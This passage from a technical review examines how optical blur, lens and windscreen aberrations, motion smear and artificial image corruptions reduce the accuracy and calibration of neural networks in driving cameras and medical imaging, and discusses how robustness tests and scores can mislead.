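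A supplier who sets an MTF limit for the glass alone may therefore scrap windscreens that would have worked well with their cameras and approve others that won't. Testing each windscreen with its own camera would avoid this, but it would come late in production, when replacing a part is expensive. Fitting the glass into the car body can also change its shape and internal tension, and so its optical quality.

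### Segmentation through simulated windscreens

Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) measured the effect on networks in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*. They simulated windscreens from Zernike coefficients, and the predicted MTF curves agreed well with those measured on a real windscreen. They then blurred images from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with a camera on the car's roof, and passed them to HRNet, a convolutional network that labels every pixel.

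HRNet became less accurate as the blur increased, and defocus reduced its accuracy more than either type of astigmatism did. A network from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, responded similarly. That network also detects vehicles, traffic lights and signs, so the problem extends beyond outlining objects. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Krebs, Müller and Braun in which windscreen aberrations lowered traffic-sign classification accuracy by up to ten percent.

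In 2024, the team trained a network on blurred images instead of only testing it on them. They used 5,400 training and 1,350 test images, each 1920 × 1208 pixels, from A2D2, a driving dataset recorded without a windscreen. To simulate windscreens, they drew the coefficients for defocus and both types of astigmatism evenly from −1 to +1 wavelength. For comparison, the 0.05-dioptre windscreen in the telephoto example has a defocus coefficient of about half a wavelength. The network learned to sort pixels into 19 classes, restore the sharp image and estimate the three coefficients.

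Its mIoU peaked at 67.3% (± 0.7 points) on images about as blurred as the average training image, and was lower on perfectly sharp images. VGG-16 had shown the same kind of train-test mismatch after retraining on blurred photographs.

The way the team sampled the blur helps explain the result. If the three coefficients were independent, only about one simulated windscreen in a thousand had all of them within a tenth of a wavelength of zero, so the network learned from very few nearly sharp images. Windscreens with all three coefficients close to a full wavelength, positive or negative, were equally rare, but the score fell much more steeply for them, along an exponential curve. Rarity alone is unlikely to explain that decline, so much of it probably occurred because the blur removed information from the images.

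Wolf and colleagues recommend measuring the blur from production windscreens and training on simulated blur with the same distribution. This should work better than making the training images as sharp as possible or sampling the blur evenly. But a network tuned to the average windscreen could still do poorly on an unusually bad one, so developers also need to test it at the extremes of blur. The study did not use a measured distribution of production windscreens, so it does not show how many cars would lose a given amount of accuracy.

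Another approach is to design the optics and the network together. *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) jointly designs the optics, sensor and model, using a simulated lens described by Zernike coefficients. Wolf and colleagues consider this approach impractical for windscreens because manufacturers cannot control the glass precisely enough. One network may also perform several tasks, each of which would benefit from a different PSF.

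### Why one MTF value is not enough

Companies that supply driver-assistance cameras have begun to specify the MTF at half the Nyquist frequency (one cycle per four pixels). In the A2D2 experiment, this value predicted the network's performance less well than two measures that use the whole MTF curve, the Strehl ratio and the optical informative gain. The Strehl ratio is the area under the curve divided by the area for a lens limited only by diffraction. The optical informative gain is the same ratio calculated with the MTF squared.

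Wolf and colleagues compared the measures using Chatterjee's rank correlation, which is close to 0 when one quantity is independent of another and close to 1 when it determines the other. It suits this comparison because it does not require a straight-line relationship, and the score first rises with blur and then falls. The correlation was 0.54 for the half-Nyquist MTF and 0.75 for both the Strehl ratio and the informative gain. In theory, the informative gain also reflects the shape of the PSF, but this gave it no advantage over the Strehl ratio here.

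The half-Nyquist MTF works well for mild blur but fails for strong blur, because the MTF curve can fall to zero and rise again. For a disc-shaped PSF of width *d*, ray optics gives

MTF(*f*) = |2*J*₁(π*df*) / (π*df*)|

where *J*₁ is a standard function, the first-order Bessel function, that oscillates around zero. At half the Nyquist frequency, a disc 4.9 pixels wide leaves almost no contrast, while one 6.5 pixels wide leaves 13%. The wider disc therefore scores better, although it blurs the image more. The returning contrast is also false, since light and dark stripes have swapped places. The Strehl ratio does not have this problem, because it is equivalent to comparing the brightness at the centre of the PSF, which is about 43% lower for the wider disc.

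A carmaker that sets a minimum half-Nyquist MTF above 13% would reject both of these discs. The difficulty arises when engineers set the limit too low or use a low reading to judge how much performance a network has lost. The result comes from one network and simulated aberrations, although HRNet and the CARIAD network showed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the failure is specific to one design.

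### Overconfidence under blur

Blur also makes a network's confidence less reliable. HRNet's confidence fell as the blur increased, but its accuracy fell faster. Its calibration error was already 15.6% without simulated blur and rose further with it. In a car, other software may use this confidence to decide whether to rely on the camera, check the radar or slow down.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes whose scores differ by 3, a temperature of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 95%, and a temperature of 2 gives it 82%. The network still chooses the same class, so its accuracy does not change. However, a single temperature cannot suit every windscreen, because stronger blur requires a larger correction.

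Wolf and colleagues compared three calibration methods on A2D2. The first used a fixed temperature, the second used another network to choose a temperature for each image, and the third also gave that network the estimated Zernike coefficients. Choosing a temperature for each image reduced the calibration error by more than one percentage point. Adding the coefficients reduced it by only about another 0.025 percentage points, and this gain was statistically significant for average and strong blur but not for nearly sharp images.

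The team argues that even 0.025 points matters because, across ten million cars that each travel 200,000 km, it equates to a safety margin of 500 million km. This conversion has little meaning, since a calibration error averaged over pixels is not a rate of dangerous mistakes per kilometre. The estimated coefficients may be more useful. A car could use them to detect that heat, ageing or a stone chip had changed its windscreen, and then rely less on the camera or request a repair.

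### Realistic lens blur in tests and training

Camera lenses also have aberrations, which change with temperature and age. Beyond several metres, an automotive lens blurs objects by about the same number of pixels at every distance, so distant pedestrians, who appear smaller in the image, lose the largest share of their detail.

Lens blur also varies across the image. Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, simulated a simple two-part lens and applied its blur to computer-generated driving scenes. MTF50, a measure of sharpness, stayed the same at the centre but fell by 0.086 cycles per pixel near the edge, from about 0.2. The lens did not match the scenes' wide-angle camera, so the figures only illustrate the effect. Measuring sharpness only at the centre would miss blur at the side, where a pedestrian might step off the kerb.

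Many robustness tests imitate defocus with a uniform disc. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) introduced OpticsBench to test whether this is a good substitute. The benchmark consists of ImageNet photographs blurred with point spread functions (PSFs) calculated from Zernike polynomials. These represent astigmatism, coma, trefoil (a three-cornered blur), and defocus combined with spherical aberration. They come in five strengths and differ between red, green and blue light. The researchers matched each PSF to a disc of similar overall sharpness, so that a difference in accuracy would mainly reflect the shape of the blur.

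Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks and found that their ranking depended on the type of blur. A developer who chose a network by its score on disc-shaped blur could therefore pick one that performs worse with a real lens. At the strongest astigmatism, a conventional ResNet50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy, and a version trained for robustness lost 52. The researchers note that real lenses usually blur a whole image less than this, although small objects can lose a similar share of their detail.

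Training with realistic blur recovered part of the loss. The method, OpticsAugment, applies a randomly chosen PSF to each training image and blends the result with the original in random proportions. The table shows how many percentage points it added on a 100-class version of OpticsBench:

| Network | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt50 | 17.4 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 13.8 |
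| ResNet101 | 10.0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| MobileNet | 8.1 | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| EfficientNet | 8.5 | 12.9 | 7.4 |

Every network gained most at strength 3, the strength used in training. ResNeXt50 gained least on disc-shaped blur, which was absent from its training, so the mismatch between training and test blur depends on shape as well as size. Across all five strengths, it gained an average of 21.7 points on OpticsBench and 6.8 on a broader benchmark that includes noise and weather. It did not become more robust to JPEG compression or low contrast. The comparison networks had no other data augmentation (random changes to the training images), so the gain over a network with a modern training procedure would probably be smaller.

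Müller, Braun and Keuper later added PSFs from real lens designs in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (2025). They selected 100 designs from a collection of 718 and tested both object detectors and classifiers. Performance again varied considerably with the blur. The designs are for photographic lenses. The simulation pairs blurrier lenses with larger pixels, as a camera designer might. This makes the test realistic for cameras whose lens and sensor are well matched, but it understates the harm when a carmaker puts a poor lens in front of a sensor with small pixels.

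### Movement during the exposure

A sharp lens still produces a blurred image if the scene moves across the sensor while it collects light. An object that moves sideways at speed *v* travels a distance *vt* during an exposure of length *t*. By the pinhole formula, at a distance *d* this covers

smear in pixels = focal length in pixels × *v* × *t* / *d*

With the example camera and a 10 ms exposure, a cyclist crossing 20 m away at 5 m/s smears over 2,059 × 5 × 0.01 / 20, or about 5 pixels. At 100 m, the smear and the cyclist are both a fifth as large in the image, so the smear is about one pixel. The smear corresponds to 5 cm in the scene at any distance, so it always removes the same share of the cyclist's detail.

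Rotation is different. If the car turns at a rate ω, in radians per second, the whole scene moves across the image:

smear in pixels ≈ focal length in pixels × ω × *t*

This holds near the centre of the image, and the blur does not depend on distance. A turn of 20° per second (0.35 radians per second) smears everything by about 7 pixels in 10 ms. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers 51 pixels at 20 m and keeps a recognisable outline. At 100 m the same pedestrian covers only 10 pixels, so the smear is more than two thirds of their width. Pitching over a bump smears the image vertically in the same way.

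Driving straight ahead causes less blur in the middle of the view. An object at a sideways distance *x* from the camera's path moves outwards in the image as the car approaches, by focal length × *x* × *v* × *t* / *d*². The table compares these movements, with the telephoto camera from the windscreen example in the last column:

| Movement | Smear at 1 ms | Smear at 10 ms | Telephoto at 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
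| Cyclist crossing at 5 m/s, 20 m away | 0.5 pixels | 5 | 21 |
| Cyclist crossing at 5 m/s, 100 m away | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Car turning at 20° per second, any distance | 0.7 | 7 | 29 |
| Sign 3 m to the side and 20 m ahead, car at 100 km/h | 0.4 | 4 | outside the view |
| Sign 3 m to the side and 100 m ahead, car at 100 km/h | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Vehicle motion causes the most blur in cameras that face sideways. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 100° view has a focal length of about 806 pixels. At 100 km/h, a parked bicycle 5 m away would smear across about 45 pixels during a 10 ms exposure.

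Because the variances of separate blurs add, they can be compared to find whether the windscreen or the motion blurs the image more. In the telephoto image, the windscreen's blur disc is 4.9 pixels wide and contributes a variance of 4.9²/16, or 1.5 square pixels. A turn at 20° per second contributes 0.7 square pixels during a 1 ms exposure and 69 during a 10 ms one. In bright daylight, when exposures are short, a better windscreen would therefore improve sharpness more than removing the motion blur would, but it would hardly help in a long exposure during a turn.

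### Night driving and flickering lamps

Boyle, Kühne and colleagues (2025) state in *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow* that a conventional camera needs an exposure of 0.5 to 1 ms at 400 lux. A lit street at night might have 10 lux, so the camera would need 20 to 40 ms there to collect the same amount of light.

Raising the sensor's gain or widening the aperture also brightens the image, but *DiffPhysCam* (2025) explains that higher gain amplifies noise and a wider aperture reduces the range of distances in focus. A wider aperture also increases the blur from the windscreen. Car cameras usually have a fixed aperture, so their software has to balance noise against motion blur.

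*Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) tested whether a car with a cheap webcam could recognise its location on dark suburban streets. The webcam used 200 ms exposures at night and at most 67 ms by day. With the example camera's focal length, a 20° per second turn would smear a 200 ms image by 144 pixels. The car may still recognise a street from its large shapes, but a pedestrian could disappear into the smear. This is an extreme case, because modern car cameras are more sensitive and would not normally need such a long exposure.

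Cameras can need long exposures to capture LED lamps, even in daylight. Many traffic lights, electronic signs and car lamps switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. Suppose a red light flashes 100 times a second and is on for 2 ms of each 10 ms cycle. A 1 ms exposure that starts at a random moment has a 70% chance of missing the flash completely, which makes the light look off. An exposure longer than 8 ms always includes some light, and one of 10 ms records the same brightness every time.

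A camera that suppresses flicker in this way cannot shorten its exposure to freeze movement. It also needs a less sensitive setting or special pixels to avoid overexposure in sunlight. Combining several short exposures spread over the flicker cycle limits the light, but moving objects change position between exposures and can appear as a row of faint copies. Taking separate short and long exposures would let the software look for pedestrians in the short exposure and lamps in the long one.

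### Detection under motion blur

The formulas predict the size of the smear but not how many objects a detector will miss because of it. Few studies have measured those misses under controlled conditions on real roads, and much of the work on motion blur in driving relies on simulation.

*Enhanced Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles Using Imperfect Communication* (Sarlak, Alzorgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the sideways formula to decide which nearby cars should share camera images with a car that has a poor view. The method favours slower cars because their images should be less blurred. A 2025 follow-up, *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication*, keeps the formula. The 2024 experiments used pedestrians in the CARLA simulator and combined blur with visual range and radio quality, so an improvement in detection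 there would not show how much accuracy a real camera loses to motion blur alone.

*LOVON* (2025) provides evidence from a real moving camera, mounted on a legged robot. A YOLO detector missed its target in many frames while the robot was running, although the target stayed in view. The researchers measured each frame's sharpness from the strength of its edges and replaced blurred frames with the last sharp one. This raised the proportion of usable frames by about 15%, or 25% when the software also averaged the detector's confidence over time. A legged robot shakes far more than a car, so these figures do not predict losses on the road.

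Reusing an earlier sharp frame in place of a blurred one also suits a robot better than a fast car. At 100 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car moves almost a metre between frames, so an old frame gives outdated positions. A long turn can blur many frames in a row, which might leave the software with no recent sharp frame. Training the detector on motion-blurred images avoids the need for old frames.

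Researchers could test the effect of motion blur directly on the road by mounting two identical cameras side by side, one with a 1 ms exposure and the other with 10 ms, and running the same detector on both. They would need to record in enough light to keep noise low in the short exposures, and report missed pedestrians separately for turns and straight driving. Retraining the detector on the longer exposures would then show how much of the loss in detection came from the mismatch between training and test images.

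Event cameras avoid long exposures because each pixel signals changes in brightness within microseconds. Boyle and colleagues compared one with a conventional camera by filming a disc spinning at 360 revolutions per minute. The conventional camera's 0.87 ms exposure smeared the disc's edge over about 9 pixels, too much to measure its movement accurately. The event camera's data gave a speed of 359.6 revolutions per minute. The team also pointed an event camera at the road to estimate a car's speed, at up to 32 m/s (115 km/h). These tests measured movement, so they do not show whether an event camera would detect more pedestrians at night.

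## Tests that degrade images artificially

Recording the same patient or road under two conditions is expensive, so researchers more often take sharp images and blur, shrink or compress them in software. The correct answer stays the same for every version of an image, and the researchers know exactly what they changed. The results still depend heavily on how they degrade the images and how they score the model.

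### Resolution sweeps

A resolution sweep tests a model on the same images at progressively lower resolutions. The levels should be in physical units, such as millimetres per pixel for a radiograph, microns per pixel for a tissue slide or pixels on target for a pedestrian. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead resized wrist radiographs to fixed widths. The originals were 1,000 to 1,600 pixels wide, so resizing to 400 pixels reduced the narrowest to 40% of their original width and the widest to 25%. Resizing to 1,400 pixels shrank some radiographs and enlarged others. Each level therefore mixed several resolutions, which makes it hard for another hospital to apply the result to its own images.

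The software also has to smooth each image before shrinking it, to avoid aliasing. Suppose a fracture appears as a dark line two pixels wide, and the image shrinks to a quarter of its width. If the software keeps every fourth pixel, the line disappears in half of its possible positions. In the other half, it keeps its full contrast but looks twice as wide. If the software averages each group of four pixels, the line always remains, at a quarter to half of its contrast. Without smoothing, researchers testing a range of resolutions would blame low resolution for missed fractures that the resizing method had erased.

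The software should then enlarge the image to the model's usual input size, as *LR0.FM* did. Without this step, objects become smaller as well as less detailed, as they did when researchers tested ResNet-50 on 64-pixel inputs. To test the effect of object size alone, a developer can blur all the images to the same level and vary only the size.

A plot of accuracy against resolution needs enough resolutions to show where accuracy starts to fall, and a line marking the accuracy of random guessing. Testing at a single resolution can mislead, because the models in *LR0.FM* lost little accuracy at 64 pixels but much more at 16.

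The plot should also include a curve for models retrained at each level of degradation, to separate errors caused by train-test mismatch from those caused by lost information. Without that curve, a hospital might buy a higher-resolution detector when retraining the model would have been enough.

Human readers provide another comparison. If radiologists can see a fracture that the network misses, the image must contain the necessary detail. The detail may be there even when they can't see it, since an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' model detected some fractures that were invisible to human observers. Readers should see the degraded version of an image before the sharp one, or they may remember the answer. According to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), Dodge and Karam found that people coped better than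 convolutional networks with blur and noise, even when the networks had been trained on blurred and noisy images.

### Blur and noise in wrist radiographs

The scaphoid is a small bone in the wrist, and a fracture in it may show only as a faint line. Lin and colleagues tested EfficientNetB1, a convolutional network, on 640 radiographs from one hospital system, 295 of them with a fracture. Software cropped each radiograph to the bone and resized the crop to 240 × 240 pixels. The table gives results for some of their 44 altered test sets. The error counts were calculated from the published precision (the share of reported fractures that were real) and recall.

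| Test images | Accuracy, % | False alarms among 345 normal wrists | Missed fractures among 295 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0 | 25 | 26 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 pixel | 84.2 | 74 | 27 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 pixels | 72.0 | 132 | 47 |
| Radiograph shrunk to 1,000 pixels wide | 86.7 | 47 | 38 |
| Radiograph shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9 | 155 | 25 |
| Strongest grey noise | 77.3 | 110 | 35 |
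| Strongest coloured noise | 82.2 | 77 | 37 |
| JPEG compression, strength 70 | 86.1 | 35 | 54 |
| JPEG compression, strength 90 | 76.6 | 124 | 26 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0 | 11 | 136 |

Blur and shrinking caused far more false alarms than missed fractures. On radiographs 400 pixels wide, the network missed one fewer fracture than on the clean images but reported fractures in 45% of the normal wrists. Contrast enhancement had the opposite effect and made the network miss almost half of the fractures. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice this difference, although a missed fracture and an unnecessary follow-up scan have very different consequences.

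Lin and colleagues kept the decision threshold at 0.5 throughout. A higher threshold might have removed many of the false alarms on blurred images, but they did not report AUC, which would show whether the network still ranked fractured wrists above normal ones. They also did not retrain the network at each level of degradation or ask people to read the degraded images. The results show that this network needs sharp images if used without changes, but not that blurring removes the information needed to detect a fracture.

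The blur levels are also hard to apply elsewhere because they are measured in pixels. If a crop shows 30 mm of the wrist, each pixel covers 0.125 mm, and the strongest blur is about 0.9 mm wide at half its height. For JPEG compression, the article's text gives accuracies of over 81% at the strongest setting and 90% at strength 70, both higher than the figures in its table.

Lin and colleagues also took screenshots of the radiographs in ordinary viewing software, as a doctor might when sharing an image in an emergency. Accuracy was 82.8% for screenshots of 550 × 780 pixels from one viewer and 78.1% for screenshots 600 pixels wide from another. Both were within four points of the 81.7% from the simulation, which used software to shrink the radiographs to 600 pixels wide. The gap between the viewers suggests that their display settings or resizing methods matter too. Zooming in on the bone before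 taking the screenshot would keep more detail.

### Corruption benchmarks

A sweep varies one kind of degradation, while a corruption benchmark covers many. Hendrycks and Dietterich created the best-known one, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet photographs. Only about a third of the corruptions reduce effective resolution:

| Effect on the image | Corruptions in ImageNet-C |
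|---|---|
| Removes fine detail | Defocus, motion, zoom and frosted-glass blur; pixelation |
| Removes some fine detail and adds artefacts | JPEG compression |
| Hides detail without blurring it | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; snow; frost |
| Changes brightness or contrast | Brightness, contrast, fog |
| Stretches or squeezes small regions | Elastic transformation |

None of the corruptions in ImageNet-C makes whole objects larger or smaller. Its companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, includes sequences of frames in which the scale of a photograph changes gradually. On these sequences, ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

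For each corruption *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*)

The mean score over the 15 corruptions (mCE) can hide a weakness to low resolution. VGG-19 had an mCE of 89%, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet overall. Its score was 68% for brightness but 102% for pixelation, where it did slightly worse than AlexNet despite being far more accurate on clean photographs. A developer who expects coarse images should check the separate scores for blur and pixelation.

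Being more accurate on clean images also improves a network's mCE. ResNet-50's mCE was 77%, but when Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, its score was 105%. It lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet but had a better mCE because it started from a higher accuracy.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to three object detection datasets. Faster R-CNN, a widely used convolutional detector, kept 60% of its clean score on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. The Pascal VOC figure is not directly comparable with the other two because its rule for matching boxes is more lenient than the one COCO and Cityscapes share. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

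For most corruptions, a detector with a stronger network gained about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones. The blur corruptions were an exception, so a developer cannot assume that a better score on sharp images will carry over to blurred ones. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of random paintings raised the average precision on corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2% to 17.2%, with almost no loss on clean ones. Repainting changes texture but keeps shape, which probably makes the detector rely less on fine texture.

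*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a medical benchmark covering 12 datasets and 9 types of imaging, with corruptions chosen to suit each. All the datasets include pixelation and JPEG compression. Tissue slides also get defocus, motion blur, air bubbles and stain deposits, while radiographs and CT slices get Gaussian blur and several kinds of noise. The benchmark does not vary slice thickness or the reconstruction kernel, so a good score gives little information about how a model will handle those settings.

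Averaged over the 12 datasets, accuracy with every class weighted equally fell from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer, from 80.5% to 65.9% for VGG16 and from 75.4% to 56.2% for ResNet50. ResNet50 was the weakest of the three, although it had done better than the VGG networks on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set may explain the reversal. Robustness on everyday photographs is a poor basis for a hospital's choice of network.

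The papers that introduced ImageNet-C and the driving benchmark advise against training on the corruptions used in the test, because the score would then overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar faults. Di Salvo and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet18. Training on all the medical corruptions raised its AUC on corrupted images by 9.2 points on average. When they left out the tested category during training, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from RandAugment, a standard method that applies general-purpose image changes. Training on a simulated fault is still sensible if a hospital expects to encounter that fault, but the larger gain then depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real one.

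### Differences between patient groups

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, degraded images and compared the results between groups of patients. They trained networks on chest radiographs from the CheXpert collection and tested them on 38,240 other CheXpert radiographs and on radiographs from a second collection, grouping patients by sex and race. In a separate test on skin images from five sites, they grouped patients by sex and age. Of their five types of change, only blur and sharpness affect resolution. The others alter brightness, contrast and gamma (the relative brightness of the mid-tones).

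The AUC for chest radiographs mostly held steady, while the rates of correct detections and false alarms shifted at a fixed threshold. As with the pathology scanners, scores can shift without changing the patients' ranking. If blur raises scores by 0.1 in one group and 0.02 in another, false alarms increase more in the first group, even though the AUC within each group stays the same. A subgroup test therefore needs to report both error rates at the threshold the hospital will use.

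Islam and colleagues found disparities for some smaller groups, such as Black patients, who made up 7% of CheXpert. Error rates varied less for vision transformers than for convolutional networks, but a transformer without pretraining on everyday photographs lost much of this advantage. Training with varied brightness, contrast and gamma made the networks more robust to those changes, but it worsened the results for women in some networks, so such remedies need to be tested on subgroups even when they help on average.

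A model can also perform differently across patient groups before any images are degraded. On unaltered skin images, DenseNet, a convolutional network, had an AUC of 0.80 for middle-aged patients and 0.70 for those over 59. The loss from degradation should therefore be measured against each group's own score on unaltered images.

Applying the same blur to everyone's images tests whether blur reduces accuracy equally across groups, but estimating the real disparity also requires knowing how often each group's images are blurred. Suppose movement blurs 30% of older patients' scans and 5% of younger patients' scans, and lowers accuracy on those scans by 10 percentage points in both groups. A test that blurs all scans equally would find no difference between the groups, although the average loss in practice would be 3 points for older patients and 0.5 for younger ones.

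### Robustness scores and their traps

Relative robustness is accuracy on degraded images divided by accuracy on clean ones:

γ = *A*(degraded) / *A*(clean)

A weak model can score well on this ratio because it has little accuracy to lose. ALBEF (4M), an image-text model, correctly identified 2.7% of aircraft at full resolution. At 16 pixels it identified 1%, which is no better than guessing. Yet its relative robustness was 37%, close to other models' highest scores.

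*LR0.FM* corrects for this by multiplying γ by a factor that approaches zero when a model's clean accuracy is close to chance:

Γ = γ × (1 − e^(−200*E*²)), where *E* = *A*(clean) − *A*(chance)

For ALBEF, *E* is 0.017 and the factor is about 0.06, which lowers the score to 2%. A model with 10% clean accuracy on the same aircraft images keeps 80% of its score, and one with 30% keeps nearly all of it.

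The correction does not solve the problem for medical tests with two possible answers. A model whose accuracy falls from 92% to 50% on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients does no better than chance, but its relative robustness is still 54% (50/92). Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing them avoids this. For the wrist radiographs, relative robustness under the strongest blur is 78%. But labeling every wrist normal would be correct 54% of the time, and the network kept only 48% of its advantage over that baseline.

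Averaging over datasets can also hide differences between them. *LR0.FM* ranked 66 models by their average robustness at 16 pixels. This ranking was almost the same as the one on ImageNet alone (a rank correlation of 0.99) but only weakly correlated with the one on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images (0.26). On most of the 15 datasets, the models rank in much the same order as on ImageNet, so these datasets dominate the average.

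*LR0.FM* therefore proposes a weighted average, called weighted aggregated robustness:

WAR = Σ *w*(*d*) Γ(*d*) / Σ *w*(*d*)

An optimisation program gives each dataset a weight between 0.1 and 1, so that the final ranking agrees as closely as possible with the rankings on four varied datasets. This raised the correlation with EuroSAT to 0.49 but lowered the average correlation over all datasets from 0.89 to 0.87. The weights reflect how these 66 models compare, not how important each task is, and some datasets may count for very little. The researchers therefore also report the simple average. For a hospital or carmaker, results on its own task are more useful than either average.

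Even a sound robustness score can rank the worse model higher. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 75% on degraded ones with a model that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the higher relative robustness, 94% against 84%, but the second is the better choice because it is more accurate on both clean and degraded images.

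Image quality scores do not reliably predict a model's accuracy, so they cannot replace testing the model. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely an image's pixel values match the original's, so a higher value should mean a better image. In the wrist study, the model was 72.0% accurate on the most blurred images, which had a PSNR of 34.8, and 88.0% accurate on radiographs shrunk to 1,200 pixels wide, which had a lower PSNR of 33.4. Lin and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between PSNR and accuracy, but only after sorting the images into 25 groups that each mixed several kinds of degradation. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions that changed the pixels more tended slightly to do less harm. Fog, for example, changes the whole image but leaves local shapes intact, while impulse noise alters few pixels but badly disrupts a detector.

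### Synthetic tests and real changes

The main objection to artificial corruptions is that robustness to them often fails to carry over to real changes. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

ρ = *A*(shifted) − β(*A*(clean))

Here β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy typically reach on the shifted images. The researchers compared effective robustness on artificial corruptions with that on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation was only 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. Most techniques designed to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on the real shifts. Training on much larger and more varied data sometimes brought small gains.

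This is strong evidence against using a corruption average to measure general robustness. It is weaker evidence against blur tests, because ImageNetV2 was not designed to differ from ImageNet in sharpness or object size. Taori and colleagues note that a specific corruption may still predict a specific real change. Robustness to Gaussian blur was one of the better predictors of accuracy on new collections of photographs, but training on blurred images did not make models substantially more robust to those collections. Blur robustness may therefore accompany other useful properties without causing them.

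Evidence from driving is more favourable. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on daytime photographs and found that it kept 72% of its score at night. Adding repainted images to the training, which had helped with artificial corruptions, raised this to 75%. In a separate test, a detector trained on clear days kept 85% of its score in snow, or 87% with the repainted images. It lost almost nothing in rain, but many of the rain photographs showed only wet roads.

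*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between networks' average scores on artificially corrupted street scenes and their scores on ACDC, a collection of real driving images taken in bad weather and at night. It concludes that researchers do not need to collect real images of these conditions themselves. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) also finds a strong correlation for average scores, but only a weak one for artificial fog and brightness. The average can therefore correlate strongly even if the condition a carmaker is worried about is poorly simulated.

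These correlations are between raw scores, so they are consistent with Taori and colleagues' findings. A network that is better overall tends to score higher on both artificially corrupted and real images, even if no technique has made it more robust. Standard models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicted their ranking on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The driving results support using artificial corruptions to shortlist networks, but they do not show that training against those corruptions will help on the road. They also concern weather and light, so they provide little evidence about a new lens or a more distant pedestrian.

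Artificial tests can isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. When a model moves to another hospital, the patients, scanner and settings all change. In a simulation, only the blur changes, so any drop in accuracy must come from the blur. This justifies artificial tests only if the simulated blur resembles real blur. ConvFocus, the focus grader for tissue slides, failed on real scans until its simulation included noise and compression, and OpticsBench showed that networks rank differently under realistic lens blur than under uniform disc-shaped blur.

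A physically based simulation follows the order of events in the camera or scanner. It starts with images sharper than the ones it imitates, applies a measured PSF, averages the result over the new pixels, adds sensor noise and then applies the usual processing and compression. A developer can check it by recording a few real images under the same conditions and comparing them with the simulated ones in sharpness, noise and model accuracy, much as Lin and colleagues' screenshots allow a check on their shrunken radiographs. If the real and simulated images match, the developer can use the simulation to estimate how much a given amount of blur reduces accuracy, including at levels that would be difficult or dangerous to record. To estimate how many errors that blur will cause in use, the developer also needs to know how often it occurs.

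## Tests on images from real changes of equipment and conditions

Developers usually test a model on images that they set aside before training. This held-out test can miss a serious weakness when the difficult images are rare. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians in a test set are distant, and a detector finds 50% of them and 90% of the others. Its overall recall is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 90% = 88%

If the detector missed every distant pedestrian, its overall recall would still be 85.5%. Held-out images also tend to come from the same cameras or scanners as the training images, so the test includes little or no resolution shift.

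The labels can also hide the problem. People often draw the boxes on the same images that the detector receives, so they may leave out pedestrians who are too small or blurred to see, and the test then doesn't count these pedestrians as misses. Labels based on images from a telephoto camera that filmed the same scene would include more of them.

### Scores by size and sharpness

A stratified test divides the images into groups, or strata, by the detail they contain and gives a score for each. The groups should use the measure that limits detail in each kind of image:

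| Images | Measure | Example groups |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Height of the object in pixels at the network's input | Under 20, 20–40, 40–80, over 80 |
| CT nodules | Slice thickness | Up to 1.25 mm, 1.25–2.5 mm, over 2.5 mm |
| Radiographs | Millimetres per pixel at the network's input | Under 0.3, 0.3–1, over 1 |
| Tissue slides | Microns per pixel of the patch | Up to 0.375, 0.375–0.75, 0.75–1.5, over 1.5 |

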